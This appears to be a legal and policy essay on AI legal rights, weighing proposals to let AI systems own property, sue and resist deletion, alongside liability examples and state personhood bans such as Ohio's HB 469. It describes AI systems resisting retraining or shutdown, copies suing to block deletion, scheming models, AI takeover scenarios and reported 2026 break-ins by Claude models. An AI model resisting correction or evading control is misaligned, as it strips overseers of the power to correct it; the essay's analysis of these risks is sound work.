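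An AI system that is better than people at everything might still hire them to free its computing power for other work. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and never has enough computer chips. It can't use the computing power that controls repair robots to search for primes. It might therefore pay people, perhaps with designs for new medicines, to maintain its computers.

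This works only if the system is short of something that people can do without. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, so a system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark."

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, also objected that comparative advantage guarantees people some wage but not one they can live on, and that a far more intelligent system might find that explaining a job to a person took more effort than the work was worth. Salib agreed that either could happen. He thought the scheme could survive as long as neither side could clearly see an end to profitable trade.

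Filan also worried that both sides might foresee AI systems becoming overwhelmingly strong. Humans would then have a reason to strike early, and AI systems would have a reason to strike before that. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this, but replied that nations usually trade with weaker neighbours instead of invading them, even when an invasion would easily succeed.

Another objection is that buyers cannot check some of the work an AI system might sell, such as a vaccine that works at first and kills people five years later. Salib answered that the time limit for suing often starts only when the victim discovers the injury, or could have discovered it. That helps with ordinary fraud, but it would not help if the injury left no functioning court or if the seller had spent its money by then.

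### Rights that make AI systems stronger

Part III of the article considers the danger that AI systems would use their earnings to buy weapons, influence or better hardware. Salib and Goldstein think rights would increase the overall risk only if a moderately powerful system received them, used them to gain power, and became so strong that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. Otherwise, they argue, rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway.

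That argument assumes that war is practically certain without rights, which follows from the invented payoffs in the starting game. If developers could keep such systems under control for many years, or train them to share human goals, giving the systems money and independence could create a new danger.

To prevent AI systems from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein would make the systems' rights conditional on new duties. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they used their computing power and hand over copies of their weights. A system that broke these rules could lose money or be barred from some kinds of business. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone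 yet.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. By granting them to weak systems, people would give up the chance to exploit those systems and so show that they were sincere. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights might be hard to withdraw, but expect that people would unite to override them after a frightening attack. That expectation is in some tension with their scheme, which depends on AI systems trusting that people will respect their rights, because the systems will have less trust in rights that are easier to revoke.

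In the meantime, the rights would limit oversight. Salib told Filan that the package of rights would have to include something like a right not to be simply turned off, because an AI system can't bargain freely with a company that may delete it for dealing with someone else. A developer that wanted to stop and rerun a rights-holding system, as Anthropic did with its models after the 2026 break-ins, might need the system's agreement, or might be sued for damages or for a court order blocking the shutdown.

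Some oversight would remain. Developers could test a system before release, and regulators could impose stricter reporting requirements on one that did badly. Customers could refuse to hire a system that did not accept monitoring. But Salib thought that a test that could lead to deletion or retraining would give a capable system the same reason to resist that being owned gives it now.

Training raises a similar problem because it can change a system's goals. A system that acquired rights partway through training might refuse to continue. Salib, who had not considered this before the interview, thought it could limit how capable such systems became, and that this might be a good thing.

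### What developers would do

The starting game gives "humans" one set of gains, but the company that built an AI system may not be among the people who benefit from trading with it. If a hospital bought a new treatment from the system, the system would keep the payment, and the developer that paid to train it would receive nothing.

Salib described two versions of the law to Filan. In one, Congress grants the rights to every AI system above a certain level of ability. He accepted that developers would then find it very hard to make money from such systems, and would either not build them or move to another country. They might also stop trying to make their systems act independently, because only systems that pursue goals would qualify. Filan pointed out that such a law would work much like a pause in AI development.

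In the second version, the AI system owes its developer a share of its revenue, perhaps 15% or 20%, until investors have earned a hundred times their investment. Salib took this idea from OpenAI, which had a similar cap on its investors' returns, and remarked that the cap did not seem to have put anyone off. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured later in 2025, and some investors had made their funding conditional on the change.

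The worked example shows how much a revenue share could matter. Under existing law, the developer takes medium care and releases any system that would bring it more than $22m.

| Developer's share of the system's earnings | What the system must earn before the developer will release it |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $22m |
| 20% | More than $110m |
| 15% | More than $147m |
| None | No amount is enough |

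A lower share keeps some dangerous systems off the market but also blocks useful ones. With medium care, a system costs society $30m in precautions and expected harm. If it earned $100m, it would probably be worth having, but a developer with a 20% share would receive only $20m and would not release it.

Filan noted that the developer's payment also acts as a tax on trade between people and AI systems. The scheme depends on that trade being profitable. Salib agreed that the tax would discourage some bargains and that, where peace was only just worthwhile, even a small tax could make war the better option. A cap would limit this effect because the tax would eventually end.

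Developers could also protect their income by not looking for the abilities that would qualify a system for rights, or by not reporting them. Salib and Goldstein would give rights to systems that can plan, anticipate others' reactions and threaten people, so a developer that found these abilities in its own system would soon lose ownership of it. Independent testers would therefore have to decide which systems qualified.

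A developer could also train its system to want to work for it for nothing. The system could then hold every right on the list and still hand over its earnings. Such a system would be less likely to fight its developer, which is part of what Salib and Goldstein want. But it might be no safer for strangers than the "AI henchmen" that worry O'Keefe and colleagues.

Some people in the AI industry are nevertheless sympathetic to the idea. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviewed Assadi, who wrote the essay "The Case for AI Property Rights" and is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI developers.

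### Who pays when an independent AI system causes harm

Salib told Filan that the developer should not bear all the liability for an AI system it no longer controls. He would make the system, which would have its own money, an additional defendant and put much of the liability on it. The developer would remain liable if it had trained the system negligently.

In the earlier example of an additional defendant, the developer paid $600m into a fund, so it had its own money at stake. An independent AI system would pay victims from its own earnings. Suppose the system has $500m when it causes the $1,000m accident. Victims collect that $500m first, then have a 60% chance of recovering the rest from the developer. The developer's expected payment falls from $600m to $300m, so it takes low care instead of medium care.

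| AI system's own money | Developer's expected payment | Share of losses victims recover on average | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600m | 60% | Medium care |
| $100m | $540m | 64% | Medium care |
| $500m | $300m | 80% | Low care |

Victims are better off after an accident if the AI system is rich, but accidents become more likely once it has more than about $167m. A legislature could correct this by letting the AI system recover its payment to victims from a negligent developer. If that claim had a 60% chance of success, the developer's expected payment would return to $600m.

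A revenue share would also encourage care, because the developer would lose its share of all future earnings if the accident ruined the AI system. In the $500m case, a share worth more than $200m would restore medium care. This incentive would disappear once the developer reached its cap, because it would have no more income to lose.

Filan suggested making AI systems buy liability insurance from their developers, so that the developer would pay for accidents and have a strong reason to build safe systems. Salib objected that a developer with no competitors could charge almost any price, since the system could not operate without the insurance. Letting the system choose another insurer would lower the price, but it would also weaken the developer's incentive to make the system safe.

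Salib was less worried than most economists about an AI system that could not pay in full. The law lets people and companies escape some debts through bankruptcy, but it need not let AI systems do so. A system that owed more than it had could keep working until it had paid its victims. He recognized that this might fail for a system that earned little, such as one that newer models had made obsolete.

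### Deals between developers and their own models

A developer could also pay an AI system for its cooperation without giving up ownership of it. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers offer deals to models that have the wrong goals but are still too weak to take control. For instance, a model might reveal its real aims in return for a later reward.

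Such a promise would not currently bind the developer. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system can try to negotiate with its owner for a share of what it earns, but the owner is free to break the deal at any time.

A developer could get around this by making the promise to someone who can sue. It might give money to an independent trustee, with written instructions to spend it on purposes the model had chosen if the model did what it had agreed to do. The trustee would legally own the money and could sue the developer if it refused to pay in what it had promised. The AI system would need no legal capacity of its own. Memberless companies might serve a similar purpose, if courts accepted them.

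Trust law would allow some rewards more easily than others. A private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, and an AI system cannot be one. But charitable trusts are well established, and many American states also permit trusts for other purposes, such as looking after a pet, with a person appointed to enforce them. A model's request for a donation to medical research would fit the existing rules, but a request for computing time for its own project would be harder to accommodate.

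A developer would pay for such a deal for the same reasons it pays for other precautions. Suppose a model offers to reveal a fault whose repair would reduce the risk of the $1,000m accident from 2% to 1%. If the developer expects to pay $600m in the event of an accident, the repair reduces its expected liability by $6m, so it would pay up to that amount for the information and the repair together. If a change in the law cut the expected payment to $520m, it would pay at most $5.2m.

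The developer could still correct or shut down the model afterwards, because the trustee would make the payment either way. This is a large advantage over the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, at least while developers can control their systems.

The offer works only if the model believes it. Developers routinely test models with invented situations, so a model that has seen many of them has little reason to think a trust fund is real. To make its offers credible, a developer could build a public record of deals it has honoured and promise never to use fake offers in tests. It would also have to check each confession before paying, or a model could earn money by inventing faults.

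## Standing: animal and river cases, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

A trustee could sue a developer that broke a promise to its model. Standing would go further by letting an AI system sue in its own name over how its developer treated it, and ask a judge to stop the developer from altering it or switching it off.

People have already brought claims of this kind for animals and rivers. In the United States, such a claim can proceed only if the Constitution allows the court to hear it, some law gives the claimant a right to sue, and someone has authority to act for a claimant that cannot appear for itself.

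### Whales, a macaque and a river

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a self-appointed lawyer for all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins sued over a navy sonar system. He wanted the government to review the sonar's wartime use and suspend it until the review was finished. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. The claimant must have suffered a concrete injury or soon face one, the defendant must be responsible for it, and the court must be able to remedy it. In a suit brought in the name of whales, the judges found nothing in Article III that excluded animals, since companies, ships and infants can be claimants. The whales still lost, because Congress had not given them the right to sue. The Endangered Species Act lets any "person" sue, and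 its definition of the term covers companies and government bodies but not animals.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already won a permanent injunction in 2003 that restricted the same sonar in peacetime. The whales gained some protection without having standing, because the law let people sue over harm to them.

The same appeals court considered whether animals can sue again in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, allegedly photographed himself in 2011 with a camera that David Slater, a wildlife photographer, had left unattended. Slater published the pictures, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him for infringing the macaque's copyright. Two of the three judges thought the whale case was wrongly decided, but they had to follow it as precedent and accept that the Constitution allowed Naruto's claim.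 They then dismissed the claim because the Copyright Act does not authorize animals to sue.

PETA had sued as Naruto's "next friend", someone who brings a case for a claimant who cannot do so alone, such as a child. All three judges rejected PETA's claim to that role. PETA had no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and the federal rules allow next friends only for human beings.

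After a discouraging hearing, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The majority suspected that PETA was trying to avoid an unfavourable precedent and quoted an earlier judge's warning that a next friend may turn the claimant into "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case".

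New Zealand avoided that problem by choosing representatives in advance. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical Māori claims over the Whanganui River and made the river a legal person. Two people act for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by a government minister. They must act in the river's interests, and the Auditor-General audits their work.

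*First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) announced the river's first two representatives, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. The representatives' early work was modest. The NZ Herald describes the first tests of the law as the removal of some power lines and a change to the plans for a cycle bridge.

The Act does not change existing private property rights or create new rights in the water. Reynecke calls it an "instrumentally hollow framework". Alexander and colleagues argue that in cases like this the legal person is really an organization of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. If they are right, who is chosen for that organization matters more than the declaration that the river is a person.

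### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users grew attached to its warm and flattering style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February. It said it was doing so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

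Campaigners replied that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. They estimated that ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so 0.1% would still be about 800,000 people. The #keep4o movement demanded in *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that OpenAI restore the model, publish its weights and apologize.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o argued mainly from the interests of users, including disabled people who said they relied on the model. The campaigners' dossier for the justice departments of California and Delaware, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), also focuses on users, and counts 4,951 posts that gave a trusted relationship with GPT-4o as a reason to keep it. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that some supporters also called the replacement cruel and a violation of the model's own rights.

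Meanwhile, other people were suing OpenAI over what GPT-4o had told them or their relatives. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. One suit described by Futurism alleges that GPT-4o pushed a troubled man to kill his mother and then himself. A court that asked people who knew GPT-4o what should happen to it would have heard opposite answers from a grateful subscriber and a bereaved parent.

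### From complaint to temporary order

GPT-4o could not have sued under the rule in the whale and macaque cases, because no statute gave it a claim. If Congress had authorized AI systems to sue over their own deletion or alteration, and had let any regular user act as next friend, a user could have filed a complaint in the model's name the day after OpenAI's announcement. The user would also have asked for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

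A federal judge would consider whether the claim was likely to succeed, whether the model would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest required. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which also concerned sonar and whales. The Court lifted restrictions on the navy's exercises because it found that the public interest in a well-trained navy outweighed the environmental groups' concerns.

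A developer with evidence that its model was dangerous could make a similar argument about public safety. Without such evidence, it might well lose the first hearing. Because deletion is permanent and a two-week delay seems to do little harm, a judge with a few hours to decide might order the delay, which the court could correct later if it was a mistake.

A court can act within days. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that four days later a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until 6 May and to hand over his chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had already suspended the account and, according to The Decoder, agreed to the block but rejected her other demands. An order blocking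 the company's own plans would have been harder to win.

In federal court, a restraining order issued without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction, which follows a proper hearing, can last until the end of the trial, which may be years away. A temporary order may also last a long time if that suits the parties. In a trademark dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026), OpenAI proposed leaving a restraining order against it in force and moving the next hearing from April 2026 to January 2027.

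The danger depends on what the judge forbids.

| Order | What the developer cannot do | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | Delete the last copy | Small, if the developer protects the copy from theft |
| Leave the system unaltered | Retrain it, or possibly add safeguards | A known fault may remain |
| Keep the system running | Withdraw it or shut it down | The system may go on causing harm |

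Keeping the weights would have cost OpenAI little. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the company kept offering the model to software developers through its programming interface after removing it from ChatGPT. Courts already order companies not to delete data. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Appeals ChatGPT Data Preservation Order In New York Times Copyright Case* reports that in 2025 the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs indefinitely, and that OpenAI challenged the order as a breach of users' privacy.

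An order to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have been far riskier, because vulnerable people would have kept talking to it. An order against altering the model would have been hard even to interpret. If OpenAI had stored the original weights and retrained a copy, the judge would have had to decide whether that altered the claimant.

### Orders, damages and delay

Suppose a developer discovers a fault that gives its system a 0.5% chance each day of causing the $1,000m accident in the worked example, and a court order prevents the developer from fixing the fault or shutting the system down.

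| Length of the delay | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.0% | $10m |
| 14 days | 6.8% | $68m |
| 23 days | 10.9% | $109m |
| 180 days | 59.4% | $594m |

A defendant must usually give two days' notice before asking a federal judge to lift a restraining order, although the judge can shorten that period. The order in the stalking case was to last 23 days. So even a fast court might act too slowly when a fault is serious.

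The order could also weaken the developer's incentive to contest it. A developer that obeyed the order could argue that it had not been careless, and if this cut its chance of paying from 60% to 20%, its expected payment would fall to $200m. Federal courts normally require security from the claimant to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong, but that money does not compensate other people the system injures. If the system was still profitable, the developer might be content to leave it running.

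The prospect of such orders might give developers more reason to test a system before release, since correcting it afterward could be difficult. This would hold only if they still expected to pay for accidents.

A developer facing a claim for damages can still stop the system immediately and argue about the money later, but a large claim makes stopping expensive. Suppose a developer expects an accident to cost it $600m and is certain to lose a $5m claim for wrongful shutdown. If we ignore the system's revenue, shutdown is cheaper whenever the remaining risk of an accident is above about 0.8%. If the claim is worth $60m, shutdown is cheaper only when the risk is above 10%.

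### What lawsuits could achieve for AI systems

The moral case for standing starts from the possibility that some AI systems can be harmed. The philosopher William MacAskill and the psychologist Lucius Caviola brought the subject to a wide readership in July 2026 with a Guardian essay, "Could AI Be Conscious?" Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cites the essay in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) as an example of growing support for the ideas of AI consciousness and AI rights. He replies that AI systems feel nothing and that granting them rights would make them much harder to control.

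If Suleyman is wrong, current law has a gap. The developer may be causing the harm, and customers don't see what happens during training, so perhaps nobody with a right to sue would know there was a reason to. Standing would let someone bring the complaint.

A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose what it knows. The woman in the stalking case was due to receive the chat logs about a week after she sued. Records obtained in a case about a model's treatment might also reveal safety faults, which would help the victims of a later accident. But the process can be slow. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 media organizations were accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, more than two years after The New York Times sued.

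Developers that feared such suits might study their systems' welfare before release. Anthropic has begun to do so without that threat. Suleyman quotes its published constitution for Claude, which describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain, and criticizes the company for training Claude on such statements. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) points to Anthropic's commitment to preserve models' weights and interview models before retiring them. Liability could also discourage developers from studying welfare, as it can discourage them from searching for accidents, unless the law required every developer to conduct such studies.

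Some arguments for AI rights do not depend on consciousness. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) discusses rights as a counterweight to concentrated corporate power over AI and addresses the objection that legal duties alone could achieve the same goals. The sonar litigation supports that objection, since an environmental group won the order that the whales could not. A legislature could put duties on developers and let a regulator or a welfare organization enforce them in court.

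### Partial rights

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, considers how the law should treat AI systems that may be persons. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he imagines a system with a 15% chance of deserving full human rights. The law might give it 15% of the weight it gives a human being, so that a rescuer choosing between one human and a group of such systems would save the systems only if there were at least seven.

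This works badly in court. Schwitzgebel points out that cheating the system would still be profitable if the cheater owed it only 15% of the ordinary damages. An order against shutdown cannot be scaled, because the developer is either allowed to switch the system off or not. Schwitzgebel also warns that even partial protection would hamper shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification.

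Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy" rights would be more workable, with full rights in some areas and none in others. For example, the law could protect a system against robbery but not give it privacy. People could pause or modify it much more readily than they could a human adult, but only through an official process. If officials had to finish that process before anyone could pause the system, the delays in the table above would return. Officials could instead review the decision afterwards, while the system is paused and its weights are intact. Schwitzgebel would rather nobody created such systems.

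### Who speaks for the system, and for how many copies

A legislature might make the developer its system's legal representative, because the developer knows the system best and can afford lawyers. The developer would not want to sue itself, but it could use the role to sue others. If a regulator ordered a dangerous model off the market, the developer could contest the order as the model's owner and then again in the model's name, arguing that the regulator was about to destroy a being with its own interests. Brakel, who works at the Future of Life Institute, expects AI systems with the right to sue to challenge even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content.

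In the *Naruto* case, which concerned a macaque, one judge wrote that nobody knows whether animals wish to own copyrights. An AI system, unlike a macaque, can produce a statement of what it wants. The essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that systems as capable as human adults should be able to advocate for themselves instead of relying on others to protect them. Letting them do so would answer part of the judge's objection.

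A court could not safely rely on what the system says about being replaced, because developers and users can both influence its answers. The #keep4o press release alleges that OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions so that it would present its own replacement as a good thing. Conversely, a model known for pleasing people will probably tell a devoted user that it wants to stay.

Copying also creates a problem, because many copies of a model could each sue to prevent the deletion of its weights. Suppose each copy has one chance in a thousand of persuading a judge to forbid the deletion, and each judge decides independently. If 100 copies sue, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With 1,000 copies the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 at least one success is almost certain. Since identical copies have the same weights, a single order could stop the developer from retiring the model.

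If one copy lost in court, the others might still be able to sue, because a judgment normally binds only the parties and those whom they properly represented. Treating all the copies as one claimant would solve this, but then a careless or dishonest representative could lose the case for all of them, a danger that the same judge raised about next friends. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that advanced AI systems are unsuitable for personhood, even if they are conscious, because they are swarm-like.

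### Guardians and limited claims

A legislature that still wanted to give AI systems standing could adapt the guardianship arrangement for the Whanganui River. It could appoint two guardians for each model, one nominated by a regulator and the other by an independent scientific body, and exclude anyone with financial ties to the developer. A levy on all developers could fund the guardians. Only the guardians could decide whether to sue, so neither a user attached to a model nor a thousand copies of it could start a case.

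New Zealand made the river a legal person while expressly preserving other people's property rights. An AI statute could likewise preserve the power of developers and regulators to inspect, correct and shut down a system, and bar courts from issuing any order that interfered with that power. The guardians could claim damages for mistreatment that served no safety purpose, up to a limit low enough not to discourage a shutdown.

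Developers would describe every retirement as a safety measure, including those that only saved money. If damages are the only remedy, a court can decide after the system is shut down whether safety was the real reason. It could also order the developer to keep a stored copy so that a wrongful retirement could be reversed.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights, as the campaigners demanded, would have had the opposite effect, because anyone could then have run the model, with no way to recall it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already trying to build their own versions before the retirement.

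### Reports of wrongdoing by AI systems

An AI system could help expose wrongdoing without being a claimant. If a model working inside a developer found that staff had falsified a safety test, it could send a report to an address provided by a regulator. The law could forbid developers to block or destroy such reports.

This could affect safety more than a right to sue. If the reports helped accident victims prove their cases, and so raised the developer's chance of having to pay from 60% to 85%, the developer would take high care instead of medium care. It could still correct or shut down the model at any time.

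False reports would be common, because real wrongdoing is rare. Suppose models carry out a million tasks, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If they report 90 of those cases and wrongly report one in a thousand of the innocent tasks, the regulator receives about 1,090 reports, and only about 8% are true. Some of the false reports could be invented, like the tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, and others could result from users tricking a model into accusing a rival.

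The reports, along with the records the model relied on, should therefore go to an office with the staff to check them. A report should not automatically lead to a penalty. Once the office has those records, the developer should be free to retrain a model that makes false accusations. If the law treated such retraining as retaliation, a model could avoid correction by accusing its developer of something.

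## Denying every capacity: Ohio's House Bill 469 and the state bans on AI personhood

A legislature that fears lawsuits brought in an AI system's name could ban legal personhood for AI. Four American states have done this, and several others have considered it. Most of these measures are short and do not mention developers. Ohio's House Bill 469 is longer and would also determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Those liability rules could affect developers' spending on safety much more than the ban itself.

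### Laws in force and bills under discussion

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. It also covers ten other categories, including plants, weather and bodies of water. Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in its statutes, which now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

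| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | In force since 1 May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House passed HB 3546 by 94 to 2 in March 2026, and it reached the Senate's calendar in April |
| Ohio | HB 469 had three committee hearings in late 2025 |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a proposal in September 2026 |

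The Oklahoma bill has probably lapsed. PRIA's *Technology; personhood; artificial intelligence; effective date* (2026) lists no action after 21 April, and the legislature's session ended in May.

Ohio's bill is also running out of time. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the House technology committee, which he chairs. Its last hearing was on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Claggett promised amendments, but no revised version had appeared by July 2026. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the December deadline. If the bill misses that deadline, Claggett would have to reintroduce it.

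### The sponsors' reasons

Some of the earlier bans had little to do with AI. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, cited a lawsuit on behalf of Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that environmental groups opposed the bill because they thought legal personhood might help get water to the Great Salt Lake. In Washington state, a legislator proposed a similar ban three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2025) describes the laws in Idaho and Utah as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood.

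Later sponsors were more concerned with AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* lists companies that had appointed AI chief executives, candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office, and people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. Mark Pody, one of the Tennessee sponsors, also wanted to separate AI from "God-created life".

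Several sponsors want to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming AI. Cody Maynard says his Oklahoma bill would prevent the use of AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). A Kentucky proposal from the Democrat Adrielle Camuel would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

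Claggett has both kinds of reason. He believes human beings are made in the image of God and that no machine can share this status, however capable it becomes. He also wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (quoted in Evans 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*).

A ban on AI personhood reserves that status for human beings and their organizations. It does much less to hold developers accountable, because it only rules out the AI system as a defendant, and victims still need a law that makes someone else pay.

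### What a ban changes by itself

Utah's ban had almost no immediate effect on what developers pay. No American court treated an AI system as a defendant before 2024, so victims already had to sue a person or a company. *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (Utah Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the law as codifying a long-standing principle. In the worked example, the developer expects to pay $600m for an accident and takes medium care, with or without such a ban.

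The ban could matter if a court later became willing to let an AI system with no money replace its developer as the defendant. This seems unlikely, since the Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar argument without needing a statute, but ruling out the substitution does not harm victims.

A ban also protects oversight, because it would prevent a state court from hearing an AI system's own request for an order against its retraining or shutdown. But a state cannot stop Congress from letting AI systems sue in federal court, and the state's own legislature could later repeal the ban.

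Utah's ban on AI personhood may cover duties as well as rights, because the state defines legal personhood as a person's "legal rights and obligations". If a court decided that an AI system in Utah cannot owe a duty, that ruling would block the duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose and, with them, vicarious liability for an agent's wrongs. The developer in the worked example would then stay at medium care instead of moving to high care.

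It is unclear whether a single duty amounts to personhood under Utah's definition. A legislature could avoid the question by making the developer liable directly, as the Rhode Island bill would for certain injuries.

A ban also does not stop an AI system from acting through a company. Tennessee and Utah have laws that let code manage certain companies, and those companies remain legal persons. Someone could therefore put software in charge of a company's money in either state without asking a court to treat the software as a person.

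### Ohio's bill clause by clause

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains both a ban on personhood and a set of rules about responsibility. The table separates them.

| Section | What it would do | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1357.02 | Declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood | Ban |
| 1357.03 | Make any marriage to an AI system void | Ban |
| 1357.04 | Bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager | Ban |
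| 1357.05 | Bar AI systems from owning property, and attribute their assets to a responsible person | Mostly ban |
| 1357.06 | Make owners or users responsible for harm, and set conditions for suing developers | Liability |
| 1357.07 | Require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect safety, welfare or property | Liability |
| 1357.08 | Make any attempt to hold an AI system liable void | Ban |
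| 1357.09 | Require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety | Duty |
| 1357.10 | Prevent labels such as "aligned" from excusing harm by themselves | Liability |
| 1357.11 | Limit when victims can make parent companies pay | Liability |
| 1357.12 | Require reports of serious incidents | Duty |

Most of the bans would not change existing law, but the rule about company offices would. It would void the appointment of an AI system as the manager of an Ohio company, so at least one human or other legal person would have to fill the role. That would give investigators somebody to question and the company somebody who could agree to shut the system down.

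A founder might get around this by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends. If Delaware creates its artificial intelligence company, the internal affairs doctrine might also require Ohio to tolerate AI-directed companies from Delaware while forbidding its own.

The property clause could help victims collect. Manfred, the AI agent whose company was reportedly registered in Ohio, has a digital wallet. Under HB 469, the money in such a wallet would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", so that person could not tell creditors that the agent owned it.

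The bill's wording is loose, however, and covers all assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are otherwise associated with it. Read literally, it would attribute a customer's savings to an investment firm that uses AI to manage them. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, but a better draft would exclude property that already has another owner. The bill also does not specify what happens when one company developed a system and another deployed it.

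### Who would be responsible for harm

Section 1357.06(A) makes harm caused by an AI system "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". It covers direct and indirect harm, whether the system was used as intended or misused.

This could be a large improvement on existing law for the companies that Claude models broke into in 2026. Anthropic created the models and set them to work, so it would be the responsible party under almost any reading. If "responsibility" means strict liability, the companies would not have to prove that Anthropic was careless. A court might also read "indirect harm" to include purely financial losses, which victims can rarely recover by suing for negligence.

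But the bill might not create strict liability. Under section 1357.07, an owner's failure to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence". That provision would add little if owners already had to pay for every accident. A judge could conclude that section 1357.06(A) only identifies whom to sue and leaves the victim to prove the rest of the claim. The state's Legislative Service Commission seems to favour the stricter reading, because its *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) summarizes the bill as holding users liable for harm that an AI system causes.

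The definition of an owner adds to the confusion, because it includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. A developer that sells its model to a hospital seems to be an owner, because it created the model. If it is responsible for everything the model does at the hospital, its chance of paying could rise to 90%.

But Section 1357.06(B) lets victims hold developers liable for a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions. Requiring a defect would be pointless if developers were already responsible as owners for all harm. A court would probably reconcile the two parts by applying the first only to an owner that "directed or employed" the system. In ordinary use, that owner would be the hospital.

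This would make the user easier to sue than the developer. A victim who could sue either would choose the user, to avoid the difficult argument about how the developer trained its model. The developer would face a claim mainly when the user was too poor to pay, or when the user paid and then sued the developer to recover the money.

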